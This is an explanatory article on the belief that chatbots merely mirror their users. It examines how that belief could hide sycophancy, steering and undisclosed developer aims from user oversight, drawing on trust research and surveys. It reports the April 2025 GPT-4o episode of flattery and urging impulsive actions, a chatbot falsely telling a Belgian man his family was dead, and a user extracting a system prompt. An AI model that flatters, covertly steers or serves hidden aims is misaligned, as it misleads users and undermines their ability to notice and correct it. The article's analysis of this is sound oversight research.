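# The belief that chatbots are mirrors, and what it means for oversight

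## How people form beliefs about chatbots

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Most users have only a rough idea of how a chatbot arrives at an answer. Some think it works like a mirror and only reflects what they put in.

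Users read a chatbot's answers, so they are often the first who could notice that it is flattering them, steering them, or serving an aim its developer has not disclosed. The worry is that people who see the chatbot as a mirror can explain anything odd in an answer as coming from themselves, and so may look no further. No study so far appears to have measured this belief and then tested whether the people who hold it miss this sort of influence, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

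### Mental models and folk theories

A *mental model*, a term from cognitive psychology, is a person's working idea of how a system functions, which they use to predict and explain what it does. According to *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026), people build these models by using a system and drawing on what they already know and expect. A mental model can contain many errors and still work well enough until someone acts on one of them. The paper gives the example of a user who wrongly believes that a coding agent (a program that reads and edits files on request) cannot read the files listed in a .gitignore (a list of files that version-control software should skip). That user may then send sensitive data to an outside company.

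A *folk theory* is an informal explanation of a technology that lay people build from experience, hearsay and analogy. The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, adds that such theories are often partial and tacit, and that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the speaker's education. Researchers hold folk theories too, sometimes alongside a technical account. Folk theories are not clearly distinct from mental models. Sanchez and colleagues complain that researchers use the two terms interchangeably and then study them by interviews, drawings or prediction tests, with results that are hard to compare. The method matters when a survey reports what people "believe" about chatbots, because what a person tells an interviewer may differ from what that person expects from the chatbot's next answer.

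Folk theories persist because they work, up to a point. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (2026), reviewing earlier research, describes them as informal and often incomplete but still predictive. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites older work in which undergraduates pictured the internet as a "huge information resource" and had no sense of the infrastructure underneath. That picture is good enough for finding a train time but doesn't help explain why two people get different search results.

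Users cannot see how a chatbot works, so they tend to think of it as the most familiar thing that talks, another person. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* calls this a coping strategy and calls the resulting beliefs a "Theory of Machine". It also describes an experiment in which participants estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT. Some saw only a number, some also saw an explanation, and some could ask for one. Participants gave the advice more weight when they saw an explanation or could ask for one, but less when the explanation hinted at poor quality. So people do learn from cues in the conversation, but the conversation is nearly all they have to go on, and the chatbot writes half of it.

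People's beliefs about chatbots also affect how they interpret strange answers. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* summarises research in which users with a computing background or long experience read a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on, while novices thought the machine was acting on its own and found it uncanny. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users respond to manipulative conversational tactics in chatbots, argues that people who deny the system any kind of mind may resist its influence but miss subtle manipulative cues. It also argues that folk theories affect whether users blame the model, its designers or themselves. This argument is close to the worry about the mirror belief, but it is an interpretation of what participants said, and the study did not test who notices manipulative cues.

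### What goes into an answer

Suppose a student asks the chatbot on an electronics shop's website which laptop to buy for university. The student's question is only one of six things that shape the reply.

The oldest layer is text prediction. The developer runs the model over a very large amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, until it is good at guessing the next *token*, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence about a woman who, instead of turning left, turned somewhere else. The model's guesses are largely random early in training, but after millions of sentences it favours "right", "around" or "back". The result is an estimate of how likely each continuation is, given the text so far, not a stock of ready-made answers. This layer supplies most of what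 the model can tell the student about laptops, along with any bias towards particular brands in the training text. The student cannot see this layer, and chatting does not change it, because the weights stay fixed during use.

Next comes post-training, which shapes the model's manner, values and refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The company first trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Then it has the model answer prompts, scores the answers by several "reward signals" (such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users) and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The company chooses how much each signal counts. Users see none of this either, although a developer may publish a description of the behaviour it wants.

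The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or deployer gives the model before the conversation starts. The shop's prompt might contain a name for the assistant, a list of stock and a request to keep answers short. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, says that users typically see only their own messages and the replies, with some tool messages in certain cases. They may not know that other instructions exist. Anthropic publishes some of Claude's system prompts. Its *System prompts* page gives one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, but leaves out the versions for other chats. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that the published text also omits the descriptions of tools that the model receives.

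Users can also see part of what a chatbot has stored in memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, this can include past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. A user can open a summary of it and sometimes a list of sources under an answer. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the sources may not show every factor behind a response. The shop's chatbot might instead store the student's earlier orders.

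Users can see all of their own messages, but the model may not receive all of them. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model computes each reply anew from whatever text the product supplies, and that nothing carries over inside the model between replies. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the product cuts part of it off, and the *Model Spec* acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model still receives. Some models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, which users see only as a summary, if at all.

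The last factor is chance. The model produces probabilities, and the software around it usually draws from them at random, so the same question can get different answers. The user sees only the answer that was drawn. A difference between two answers therefore may not be caused by anything the user did, and one odd recommendation does not prove that somebody planted it.

### Six common misconceptions

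Lin uses a similar account to sort the slogans people repeat about language models. Each slogan is partly true but mistakes a part for the whole.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete, or "stochastic parrots" | Pretraining does teach next-token prediction | Post-training, tools and the product around the model |
| Models give the average of the internet | They learn which continuations are likely | Bland answers usually come from settings and product choices |
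| Models only memorise their training data | They do reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| Models remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, and products may add storage | Weights, current text and outside storage are separate memories |
| Post-training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Separate filters do exist | Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge |
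| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks without a human-like mind | Skill at a task is a different thing from agency |

Several of these views began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots", for instance, was shorthand for a broad critique of scale, data and social harm before it became a general theory of what models are. Lin's article is conceptual and does not measure how many people hold each view.

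The mirror belief is not on the list, but the closest entry is probably the neutral core, because an answer can only reflect the user cleanly if the system producing it adds nothing of its own. Lin's main case against the neutral core is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Its developer built political censorship partly into the weights and partly into filters in the official app. A user who asks that app about the 1989 Tiananmen protests gets a refusal or the party line, and nothing in the question explains that response.

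### Flattery, steering and undisclosed aims

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user instead of giving accurate answers or useful criticism. For example, a student says they plan to carry a heavy gaming laptop between lectures all day, and the chatbot calls it an excellent choice. Post-training can encourage this because, according to earlier research cited by Fabes and colleagues, the people who rate answers sometimes prefer a well-written reply that confirms a belief to an accurate one.

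*Steering* means that a model's answers push towards a topic, view or choice, and the user's input does not explain why. For example, a student asks only about battery life, but the replies keep returning to one brand. Lopsided training text could cause this without anyone intending it.

A *hidden developer objective* is an aim that a developer or deployer has built into a model or its instructions without disclosing it to users. For example, a shop might tell its chatbot to recommend the laptops with the highest profit margin and not to reveal that instruction. A system prompt that users can't see doesn't necessarily contain a hidden objective, since most of it may be harmless routine instructions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to never using system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The *Model Spec*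 encourages outside developers, such as the shop, to follow its principles for OpenAI's own products but does not require them to.

### Trust and reliance

*Reliance* is whether people accept, check or reject an answer. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions, takes this distinction from the automation researchers Lee and See. Trust and reliance do not always match. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, or may trust one highly because it agrees with them.

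*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is for the task at hand. The idea comes from research on industrial automation, where designers wanted to help operators decide when to rely on a machine. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter condition from that field, that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. Under this condition, a student who trusts the shop's chatbot for its friendly tone has unwarranted trust even if the chatbot is reliable. If a chatbot deserves trust on one kind of question but very little on another, a single level of trust will be wrong for at least one of them.

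Reliance needs its own measure. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, proposes measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both rates can be calculated without a questionnaire about trust. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and a user accepts 95 of them. At best, the five rejected answers were all wrong, so the user accepted every right answer but also 25 of the 30 wrong ones, catching about 17 percent of the errors. At worst, the five rejected answers were all right, and the user caught no errors.

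A second user could accept exactly 70 answers, and so appear perfectly calibrated, while accepting all 30 wrong answers and only 40 right ones. Users who know that a system is right 70 percent of the time still don't know which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore use the term *appropriate reliance* for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is over-reliance, and rejecting right ones is under-reliance.

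Making people more suspicious is therefore not a remedy in itself. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* warns that lower trust may lead people to avoid a system altogether without improving their judgement about when to use it. Experiments aimed at improving reliance have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and they count seven in which an intervention helped, five in which it did harm and six in which it had no explicit effect.

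### What users do when they oversee a chatbot

*User oversight* is the checking that ordinary users do when they notice, correct, rate, report or abandon a misbehaving model. Auditors and regulators may be able to demand the system prompt or ask a model the same question a thousand times, but a user normally has only one conversation to go on and limited patience for checking it.

Researchers mostly can't observe what a user notices, only what the user does next. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to donate. In their example, a chatbot cites an official notice for a Friday deadline. A user who asks where the notice says so is checking, one who replies that it says Monday is challenging, and one who moves on is accepting. Of the 368,644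 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7 percent were checks or challenges.

That figure does not measure how often users were right to object. A language model assigned the labels, and in a sample checked by a human reviewer, the reviewer agreed with 89 percent of the "checking" labels and 92 percent of the "challenging" ones. The records also omit people who checked elsewhere, and Biswas and Lin excluded answers that got no reply, so a user who gave up and left does not appear. The answers often gave users little to check with. About 32 percent of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, and 1.33 percent contained a written-out web address.

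Users' ratings and reports go directly to the developer. OpenAI asks users to press a "Thumbs Down" button when an answer has nothing to do with their question. Developers can also use such ratings in post-training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI later judged that the new signal had probably amplified the problem, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. It withdrew the update within days, partly because of user feedback.

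## What it means to call a chatbot a mirror

Someone who found ChatGPT oddly full of praise in the last days of April 2025 could have called it a mirror and meant any of three things. It might have been reflecting its user, if that person had been looking for compliments. It might have been reflecting the people whose writing it learned from, if they flatter one another online. Or it might have been reflecting OpenAI, if the company wanted its customers to feel good and built the product to match.

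These are three different claims about where the contents of an answer come from: the user, humanity (through the training text) or the chatbot's makers. The *mirror belief* is a strong version of the claim about the user, that a chatbot's answers merely reflect what the user put in. Hardly anyone would deny that an answer depends on the question, but "merely" means that nothing else important shapes it.

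Only the mirror belief leads people to overlook the developer. Suppose the electronics shop's chatbot keeps steering the student toward one brand of laptop. A student who thinks of it as a mirror of humanity will guess that the brand is popular in the text the model learned from. Even if that guess is wrong, it leads to further questions, such as who chose the text. A student who thinks of it as a mirror of its makers will immediately suspect the shop or the developer. A student who holds the mirror belief will look for the cause in their own messages and will probably find one, since almost any message contains something that could be read as a hint.

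The claims are not entirely distinct. People who say that a chatbot "only repeats what everyone says" can also forget the company that collected the text. But they still think the answer contains something they did not bring to it, so they have a reason to check it.

### Where the image comes from

The mirror metaphor fits the earliest chatbots best. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, describes ELIZA, a program from 1964 whose Doctor script repeated back part of what the user had typed. If someone wrote "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Its inventor, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote that he was surprised by how deeply people became involved with it. ELIZA had not learned from any text and only applied rules for rephrasing the user's statements, so it was closer to a mirror of the user than any modern chatbot is, though its replies still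 depended on the rules Weizenbaum wrote.

The best-known recent use of the image is by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, a former AI ethicist at Google now at the University of Edinburgh. Her book *The AI Mirror* (2024) describes AI as a mirror of humanity. In a 2024 interview with New Humanist, she compares the algorithm to the surface of a glass mirror and the training text to the light that falls on it. In her inaugural lecture at Edinburgh, she adds that the answers are the reflected images.

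Vallor complicates the comparison in the lecture by also describing users' prompts as "new light". A bathroom mirror stores nothing and returns only the light falling on it now, whereas Vallor's mirror answers a user's question with a composite of other people's writing that a company gathered long before. In a passage from the book quoted in the review *Shannon Vallor’s The AI Mirror*, Vallor contrasts a language model with Echo, the nymph of Greek myth who could only repeat the last words she had heard. The model returns "not our own recent utterances" but a statistical variation on the words of untold millions. Vallor is the author most closely associated with the AI mirror, yet she disagrees with the mirror belief.

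Vallor told Nautilus that ChatGPT's output reflects human intelligence, preferences and voices, "whatever we put in". By "we" she means humankind, but a user could easily take the phrase to mean their own last message and conclude that the chatbot is reflecting them, which is the mirror belief.

Vallor's version also allows for the companies' influence. She writes that mirrors magnify, hide and distort, and that the training data cover only what some people thought worth recording. Smith and Bakiner (2025), reviewing the book for a business ethics journal, add that developers frame how people use AI, so users may mistake a narrow set of interests for universal ones. They also quote Vallor's remark that all technologies are mirrors because they extend human values into the built world, which comes close to the claim that chatbots reflect their makers. OpenAI makes that claim most plainly in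 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April 2025 failure, which states that the company designed ChatGPT's default personality "to reflect our mission".

Other writers mean that a chatbot reflects its user. Vecchione (2025), in *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?*, writes that chatbots mirror users back to themselves "in unpredictable ways". The people Vecchione's team interviewed often described a chatbot more as a neutral space to unload without judgement than as someone to talk to. Some compared using it to mindful journaling. Vecchione does not report that anyone stated the mirror belief outright, but a person who treats a chatbot as a journal has little reason to ask who else influences its replies.

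The image also appears in arguments about consciousness. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reverses the mirror test, in which researchers watch whether an animal uses its reflection to examine its own body. It argues that people face the mirror when they use chatbots, and that they may see a mind there because much of what they see comes from their own idea of a mind. Vallor likewise uses the image to argue that models have no minds. Whether models have minds matters little to the question of influence, because a program without a mind can still promote one brand of laptop.

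Some critics prefer to picture a chatbot as a loudspeaker. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (2024) argues that the training text contains so many colonial viewpoints that a model's output will tend to repeat them, while seeming neutral because it comes from an automated system. Much like Vallor's, this claim is about training text, but the loudspeaker image makes it harder to forget that the views are somebody else's.

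The metaphor people choose for AI affects which questions they ask. Mishra and Henriksen (2026) argue in *The Mirror and the Black Box* that every metaphor highlights some features of AI and conceals others, and that a good one should show how the technology works and invite further inquiry. The mirror belief does little to invite inquiry, because it offers a complete explanation of any answer before the user has looked into it. It may also shift blame for false answers to the user. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of research on the subject, notes that the word "hallucination" can shift that blame from developers to models.

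### What is true in the mirror belief

A chatbot's answers depend on the user's wording, tone and views. A student who asks "2.5 kilos is fine to carry around, isn't it?" invites a different reply than a student who asks what weight becomes a nuisance. Researchers call the general pattern mirroring. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes it as one entity reflecting the features of another, which creates the impression of a copy. The paper cites work on models that imitate a user's writing style to send email on the user's behalf, and on "moral mimicry", in which a model reproduces the moral biases associated with the user's demographic group.

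A chatbot's replies can also reflect a user's earlier conversations. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reported that users' stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Users whose standing instructions ask for encouragement are also partly responsible for the encouragement they get.

Calling a chatbot a mirror leaves out the trained model and the system prompt. OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT comes close to an experiment testing their effect. The company rolled out the new model over a Thursday and Friday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and there is no reason to think they all started writing differently that week. Yet OpenAI found that the answers flattered users more, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage,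 and on Monday it began restoring the older model. If answers depended only on what users put in, none of these changes could have affected them.

A defender of the mirror belief might argue, with some justification, that the flattery was still a reflection, since the model was agreeing with whatever each user thought. But the update, not the users, changed how strongly the model reflected them.

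### Two users and one question

A chatbot can reflect its users and steer them in the same answer. Suppose opinion on a political question is measured from 0 to 100, with a neutral answer at 50. One user is at 20 and another is at 80. When they ask the same question, the chatbot gives the first user an answer at 35 and the second an answer at 75.

Each user sees an answer that leans toward their own side. The users are 60 points apart and the answers are 40 points apart, so the chatbot has reflected about two thirds of their difference. But the answers average 55, while the users average 50, so something has moved the answers up by 5 points in a way that neither user can see.

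A simple formula describes what happened:

answer = 50 + *s* + *r* × (user's view − 50)

Here *r* is the share of the user's view that the chatbot reflects, and *s* is the steering, which shifts the answer by the same amount for every user. In the example, *r* is two thirds and *s* is 5. The user at 20 is 30 points below neutral, so reflection lowers the answer by 20 points and steering raises it by 5, which gives 35. The table compares this chatbot with other possible ones.

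| Chatbot | Answer to the user at 20 | Answer to the user at 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect mirror of the user | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Neutral, with no reflection | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Two thirds reflection, no steering | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Two thirds reflection, steering of 5 | 35 | 75 | 55 |
| No reflection, steering of 5 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The last two rows show how reflection can hide steering. Without reflection, the user at 20 would get an answer at 55, on the far side of neutral, and might wonder why. With reflection, the same push produces an answer at 35, which looks like a milder version of what the user already thinks.

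Thinking carefully about a single conversation would not help much, because it gives one answer and the formula has two unknowns. The user at 20 could explain an answer at 35 by supposing that the chatbot reflects half of their view and does not steer. But a chatbot that reflected their view completely and pushed everyone up by 15 would also answer at 35. The user at 80 could explain an answer at 75 by supposing five-sixths reflection and no steering. Both users could therefore miss the steering with explanations that fit the answers they saw.

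Even comparing the two conversations does not quite settle the matter, because the calculation assumes that the chatbot reflects both users equally. If it reflected half of one user's view and five sixths of the other's, it would give the same two answers without any general push. A third user at 50 could tell these cases apart, since that user would get an answer at 55 if there were a general push and at 50 if the reflection were merely uneven.

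In real conversations, opinions are not expressed as numbers, and chance variation between answers could easily hide a difference of 5 points. The neutral point is also an assumption, and on many political questions the two sides would disagree about where it lies. Anyone who thought 55 was neutral would see no steering in the example.

### When the developer orders the mirroring

The mirror belief looks most plausible when a chatbot picks up the way a user talks, such as by answering slang with slang. But in 2025 OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to do this. According to Willison (2025), the model's system prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference as the conversation went on, followed by "Try to match the user’s vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking."

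OpenAI had not published this text. A user known as elder_plinius extracted the prompts from before and after the company's emergency fix, and Willison compared them. Leaked prompts may be inaccurate, because a model can garble its instructions when a user extracts them, but OpenAI later commented on the phrase about the user's vibe, which is good evidence that the phrase was real. In the replacement prompt, OpenAI told the model to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

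OpenAI confirmed that the line about the user's vibe did not cause the flattery, and other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. Willison had at first concluded that the line was the cause, and he later added both points as a correction.

The developer's instruction to copy the user's tone still creates a problem for the mirror belief. A user who noticed the copying would have been right that the tone was theirs but wrong to conclude that nobody else was involved, because the developer had chosen to have the chatbot copy it and could choose otherwise. So a chatbot can reflect its user and its makers at once, and following such an instruction closely makes the instruction harder to detect.

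Developers may have commercial reasons to instruct a chatbot to mirror its users. Krook argues that companies profit when users stay engaged, and that chatbots which mirror people well increase engagement and satisfaction. Copying someone's emotions can signal empathy, but Krook argues that a chatbot's empathy is false and creates unearned trust. This doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote its instruction for profit. The reason stated in the leaked prompt is more ordinary, that the conversation should feel natural.

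Krook also discusses a case in which a chatbot seems to have both agreed with a user and influenced him. In 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which shared only its name with the 1964 program. According to press reports based on his widow's account, he was in despair about the climate, and the chatbot kept reinforcing his mood. Krook interprets this as the chatbot mirroring the man's words and reasoning. But the chatbot also told him, falsely, that his wife and children were dead, which is hard to see as a reflection of anything he had said. The reports cannot establish what caused his death.

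Krook's definition of manipulation requires an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to do so, and some way for the manipulator to deny it. The mirror belief could give a company this deniability without any effort on its part, since users who think an answer came from themselves will not accuse anyone else. Krook does not discuss this belief, so the inference goes beyond Krook's own argument.

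### The argument that the belief weakens oversight

The worry about the mirror belief can now take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. Many users hold the mirror belief.
2. Users who hold it credit a chatbot's answers to themselves and do not look for other causes.
3. Other causes exist, and they are hard to see in one conversation.
4. Oversight of chatbots depends partly on users noticing when something is wrong.

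Therefore the mirror belief weakens oversight.

Surveys could settle whether many users hold the belief if their questions distinguish it from other meanings of "mirror". People who call a chatbot a mirror may mean that it reflects humanity or its makers, so counting how often they use the word does not show how many hold the belief.

The claim that believers stop looking is the least certain part of the argument, because it is about what people do with a belief. There is some reason to expect it. Mishra and Henriksen describe *epistemic vigilance*, the mental habits people use to judge information and detect unreliable sources, and a user who takes an answer for their own reflection may not think of it as having a source. But someone who believes that their wording decides the answer also has a good reason to reword the question and compare the replies, which is one of the better ways to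 discover steering. The belief also doesn't always stop people from noticing flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who had plainly noticed it and explained it as mirroring.

People may also fail to act on what they say they believe. Mishra and Henriksen compare chatbots to an optical illusion in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to a viewer who has measured them. Similarly, a person can know that a language model does not think and still treat it as if it did. Someone who tells an interviewer that a chatbot is a mirror might therefore still argue with it, thank it and doubt it as they would a person. If so, the stated belief would have little effect on what they notice.

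GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 left no doubt that causes other than the user can shape a chatbot's replies. Whether users notice these causes depends partly on how long they talk to the chatbot, and most don't talk for long. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* reports that the average interaction in WildChat, a widely used collection of real chatbot conversations, lasts only 2.5 turns per user. But an influence strong enough to do harm may also be strong enough to notice, as GPT-4o's flattery was.

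After the failure, OpenAI acknowledged its dependence on users, writing that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. The best objection comes from the same episode, because expert testers gave the early warning, not the users in the trial. If trained testers are better at noticing problems, oversight could rely on them and lose little when ordinary users miss things.

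Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the belief weakens oversight only if the people who hold it notice less than they would without it. If the other causes are too well hidden for anyone to see in one conversation, the belief does no harm. The effect also depends on what people would believe instead. A user who stops seeing the chatbot as a mirror and starts seeing it as a wise and disinterested friend may check its answers even less.

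The belief can therefore matter only when the chatbot's influence is strong enough for an attentive user to notice but weak enough for a believer to explain away. In the two-user example, a push of 5 points is probably too small for anyone to notice. Suppose instead that the chatbot pushed everyone up by 20 points and still reflected two thirds of each user's view. The user at 20 would get an answer at 50, which looks balanced. The user at 80 would get an answer at 90, which is more extreme than their own opinion. A user who suspected the developer might ask where the extra 10 points came from, while one who believed the chatbot was a mirror could decide they had sounded more certain than they felt.

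## How many people hold the mirror belief

No published survey appears to have asked people whether a chatbot's answers merely reflect what the user put in. But researchers have asked Americans for metaphors about AI and interviewed smaller groups of users about how they think chatbots work. Some of these people compare AI to a mirror, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

### A survey of metaphors

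For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues recruited 12,933 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited about 1,000 people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. Each participant completed the sentence "AI is like" and gave a reason. The researchers asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and explained that they wanted to know how people were thinking, not whether they were right. They discarded some answers, including 276 that looked too much like metaphors ChatGPT had written, and kept 11,790.

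To sort the answers, the researchers used a language model that turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, called an *embedding*. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The researchers compressed each list to 20 numbers and ran a program that groups answers lying close together. This produced 50 groups, which covered about 80 percent of the answers. The researchers then merged groups with a common theme by hand, which left 20. For example, answers about stringing ideas together and answers about a chef combining ingredients became one group called "synthesizer". Finally, they added leftover answers to the nearest group if the match was close enough, which left about 1,200 answers without a group.

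The largest groups compared AI to a tool (1,233 answers), a brain (1,187) and a search engine (1,029). The mirror group had 419 answers (3.6 percent, which the paper rounds to 4), the same number as the group that compared AI to a child.

The mirror metaphor became less common during the survey. The correlation between its monthly share and time was −0.70, compared with 0.75 for teachers and friends and 0.60 for assistants. These correlations show how steadily a share rose or fell, not by how much, and each is based on only twelve monthly figures. Still, people seem to have moved towards metaphors that treat AI as a separate party to the conversation.

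Cheng and colleagues also measured how warm the metaphors were. They started from lists of words that earlier researchers had linked to warmth or coldness, and averaged the embeddings of each list. Subtracting the cold average from the warm one gives a direction that runs from cold to warm. A metaphor's score is the cosine of the angle between its own embedding and that direction:

warmth = cos(metaphor, average of warm words − average of cold words)

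The score is close to 1 if the two point in the same direction and close to −1 if they point in opposite directions. Average warmth rose by 41 percent over the period. The measure is crude, since "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" both scored as warm, but such errors matter less in an average over thousands of answers.

### What the mirror answers mean

The researchers called the group "mirror", but they included anything that reflects, imitates or mimics humans. The table contains paraphrases of the seven answers from this group that they published as examples.

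| AI is like | What it reflects |
|---|---|
| A distorted mirror | Unclear |
| An echo chamber, because it draws on what people have told it and what it has read | Humanity, and perhaps its users |
| The magic mirror from Snow White, which answers questions but can be vague | Nobody |
| An amateur writer who roughly recreates other people's work | Humanity |
| A mimic that has learned which words belong together | Humanity |
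| A mirror of the human content it has met | Humanity |
| A mirror of the worst of humanity and of the people who create it | Humanity and its makers |

None of the seven answers clearly describes a reflection of the user. The echo chamber comes closest, because users are among the people who tell a chatbot things. The magic mirror doesn't reflect anyone, and in the story it is famous for telling the queen what she doesn't want to hear. We can't tell from seven hand-picked answers what the other 412 people meant, but Cheng and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could sort all 419 answers by meaning in an afternoon.

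Some answers in other groups are closer to the mirror belief than most of the mirror answers are. One participant compared AI to a car engine, because you get more out of it the more you put in. Another called it a machine that they fed thoughts into and got ideas from. A third wrote that AI is like a tool because everything depends on how you use it. The researchers put these answers under "tool" and "computer". All three participants treated the user's input as central, though none said it was all that matters.

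The survey was also about AI in general. Some participants were clearly thinking of chatbots, while others had in mind the Terminator or Amazon's warehouse robots. The last answers date from August 2024, eight months before GPT-4o's flattery gave many ChatGPT users a reason to wonder where its praise came from.

The participants were also younger than American adults as a whole, although Cheng and colleagues describe the sample as nationally representative. Their average age was under 38, and only 2.7 percent of those who took part in May 2023 were 65 or older. People aged 18 to 37 gave mirror metaphors significantly more often than older people did, so the true figure for American adults may be somewhat below 3.6 percent.

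### Mirror metaphors and trust

After giving their metaphor, participants rated how much they agreed that AI's output will be accurate, that AI will have a positive effect on most people, and that it will be safe and secure. Cheng and colleagues combined the ratings into a trust score on a five-point scale. They then used regression, which estimates how much each of several characteristics contributes to a prediction when the others stay the same.

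Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI accounted for 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the group each person's metaphor belonged to explained another 3 percent, and then adding scores for how warm, competent and human-like the metaphor made AI sound explained 6 percent more.

People who gave a mirror metaphor scored about 0.17 points lower on trust than otherwise similar people. The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. For people who compared AI to a thief, the gap was 0.60 points.

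The researchers also asked how willing people were to use AI, for example by relying on its information, depending on its decisions or telling it their feelings. People who called AI a mirror scored 0.07 points lower on this seven-point scale, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They trusted AI a little less, but there is no clear sign that they were less willing to rely on it.

The lower trust in this group is weak evidence against the worry about the mirror belief, even though distrustful users ought to check more. Most people in the group seem to have meant a mirror of humanity. People who think AI reflects the worst of humanity have an obvious reason to distrust it, but that reason doesn't apply to people who think the answers come from themselves. The survey also cannot show that the metaphor lowered anyone's trust, which would take an experiment that changes what people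 believe. Distrustful people may prefer unflattering metaphors, or writing "distorted mirror" may have made participants sceptical just before they answered the questions about trust.

### How users say chatbots work

Interviewers can ask specifically about chatbots and follow up on vague answers, but around twenty participants are too few to show how common a belief is. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 users in 2023 about what ChatGPT did with the text they typed. Four saw the process as something like magic, in which a message goes in and an answer comes out. Eight imagined a "super searcher" that looks up keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a "stochastic parrot" that produces one word after another according to probabilities.

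Nobody in the study described a mirror of the user, and the super searcher and the parrot both get their material from other people's writing. The closest beliefs came up when the interviewers asked how ChatGPT improves. Ten participants thought it learned from what users typed, and two of these thought it learned for them alone. One had noticed the answers getting better during a conversation. The other didn't want to share her account, in case other people's messages spoiled the model she thought she had trained. Both were wrong about the model, because its weights stay fixed during use, though ChatGPT's memory has since made their view a little more accurate.

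In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues had 21 people go through the steps of booking a hotel with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini, then draw a diagram of where their data had gone. Four people thought Gemini did most of the work itself and passed information to Google, four saw it as a window onto Google, and four thought Gemini and Google were the same thing. The other nine drew Gemini dealing directly with the booking service and left Google out.

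All 21 participants drew ChatGPT dealing directly with the booking service, and none of them included OpenAI in the diagram. They also trusted ChatGPT more than Gemini and had fewer concerns about it. One woman who thought of Gemini as part of Google said that if you aren't paying, "you're the product". People who left the company out of their diagram had nobody to suspect in this way.

These diagrams are about where data goes, so they were unlikely to reveal a belief about where answers come from. Google is also a more familiar name than OpenAI, and most of the interviews took place while Gemini was still called Bard. Still, the diagrams suggest that people can overlook a chatbot's developer without thinking of the chatbot as a mirror.

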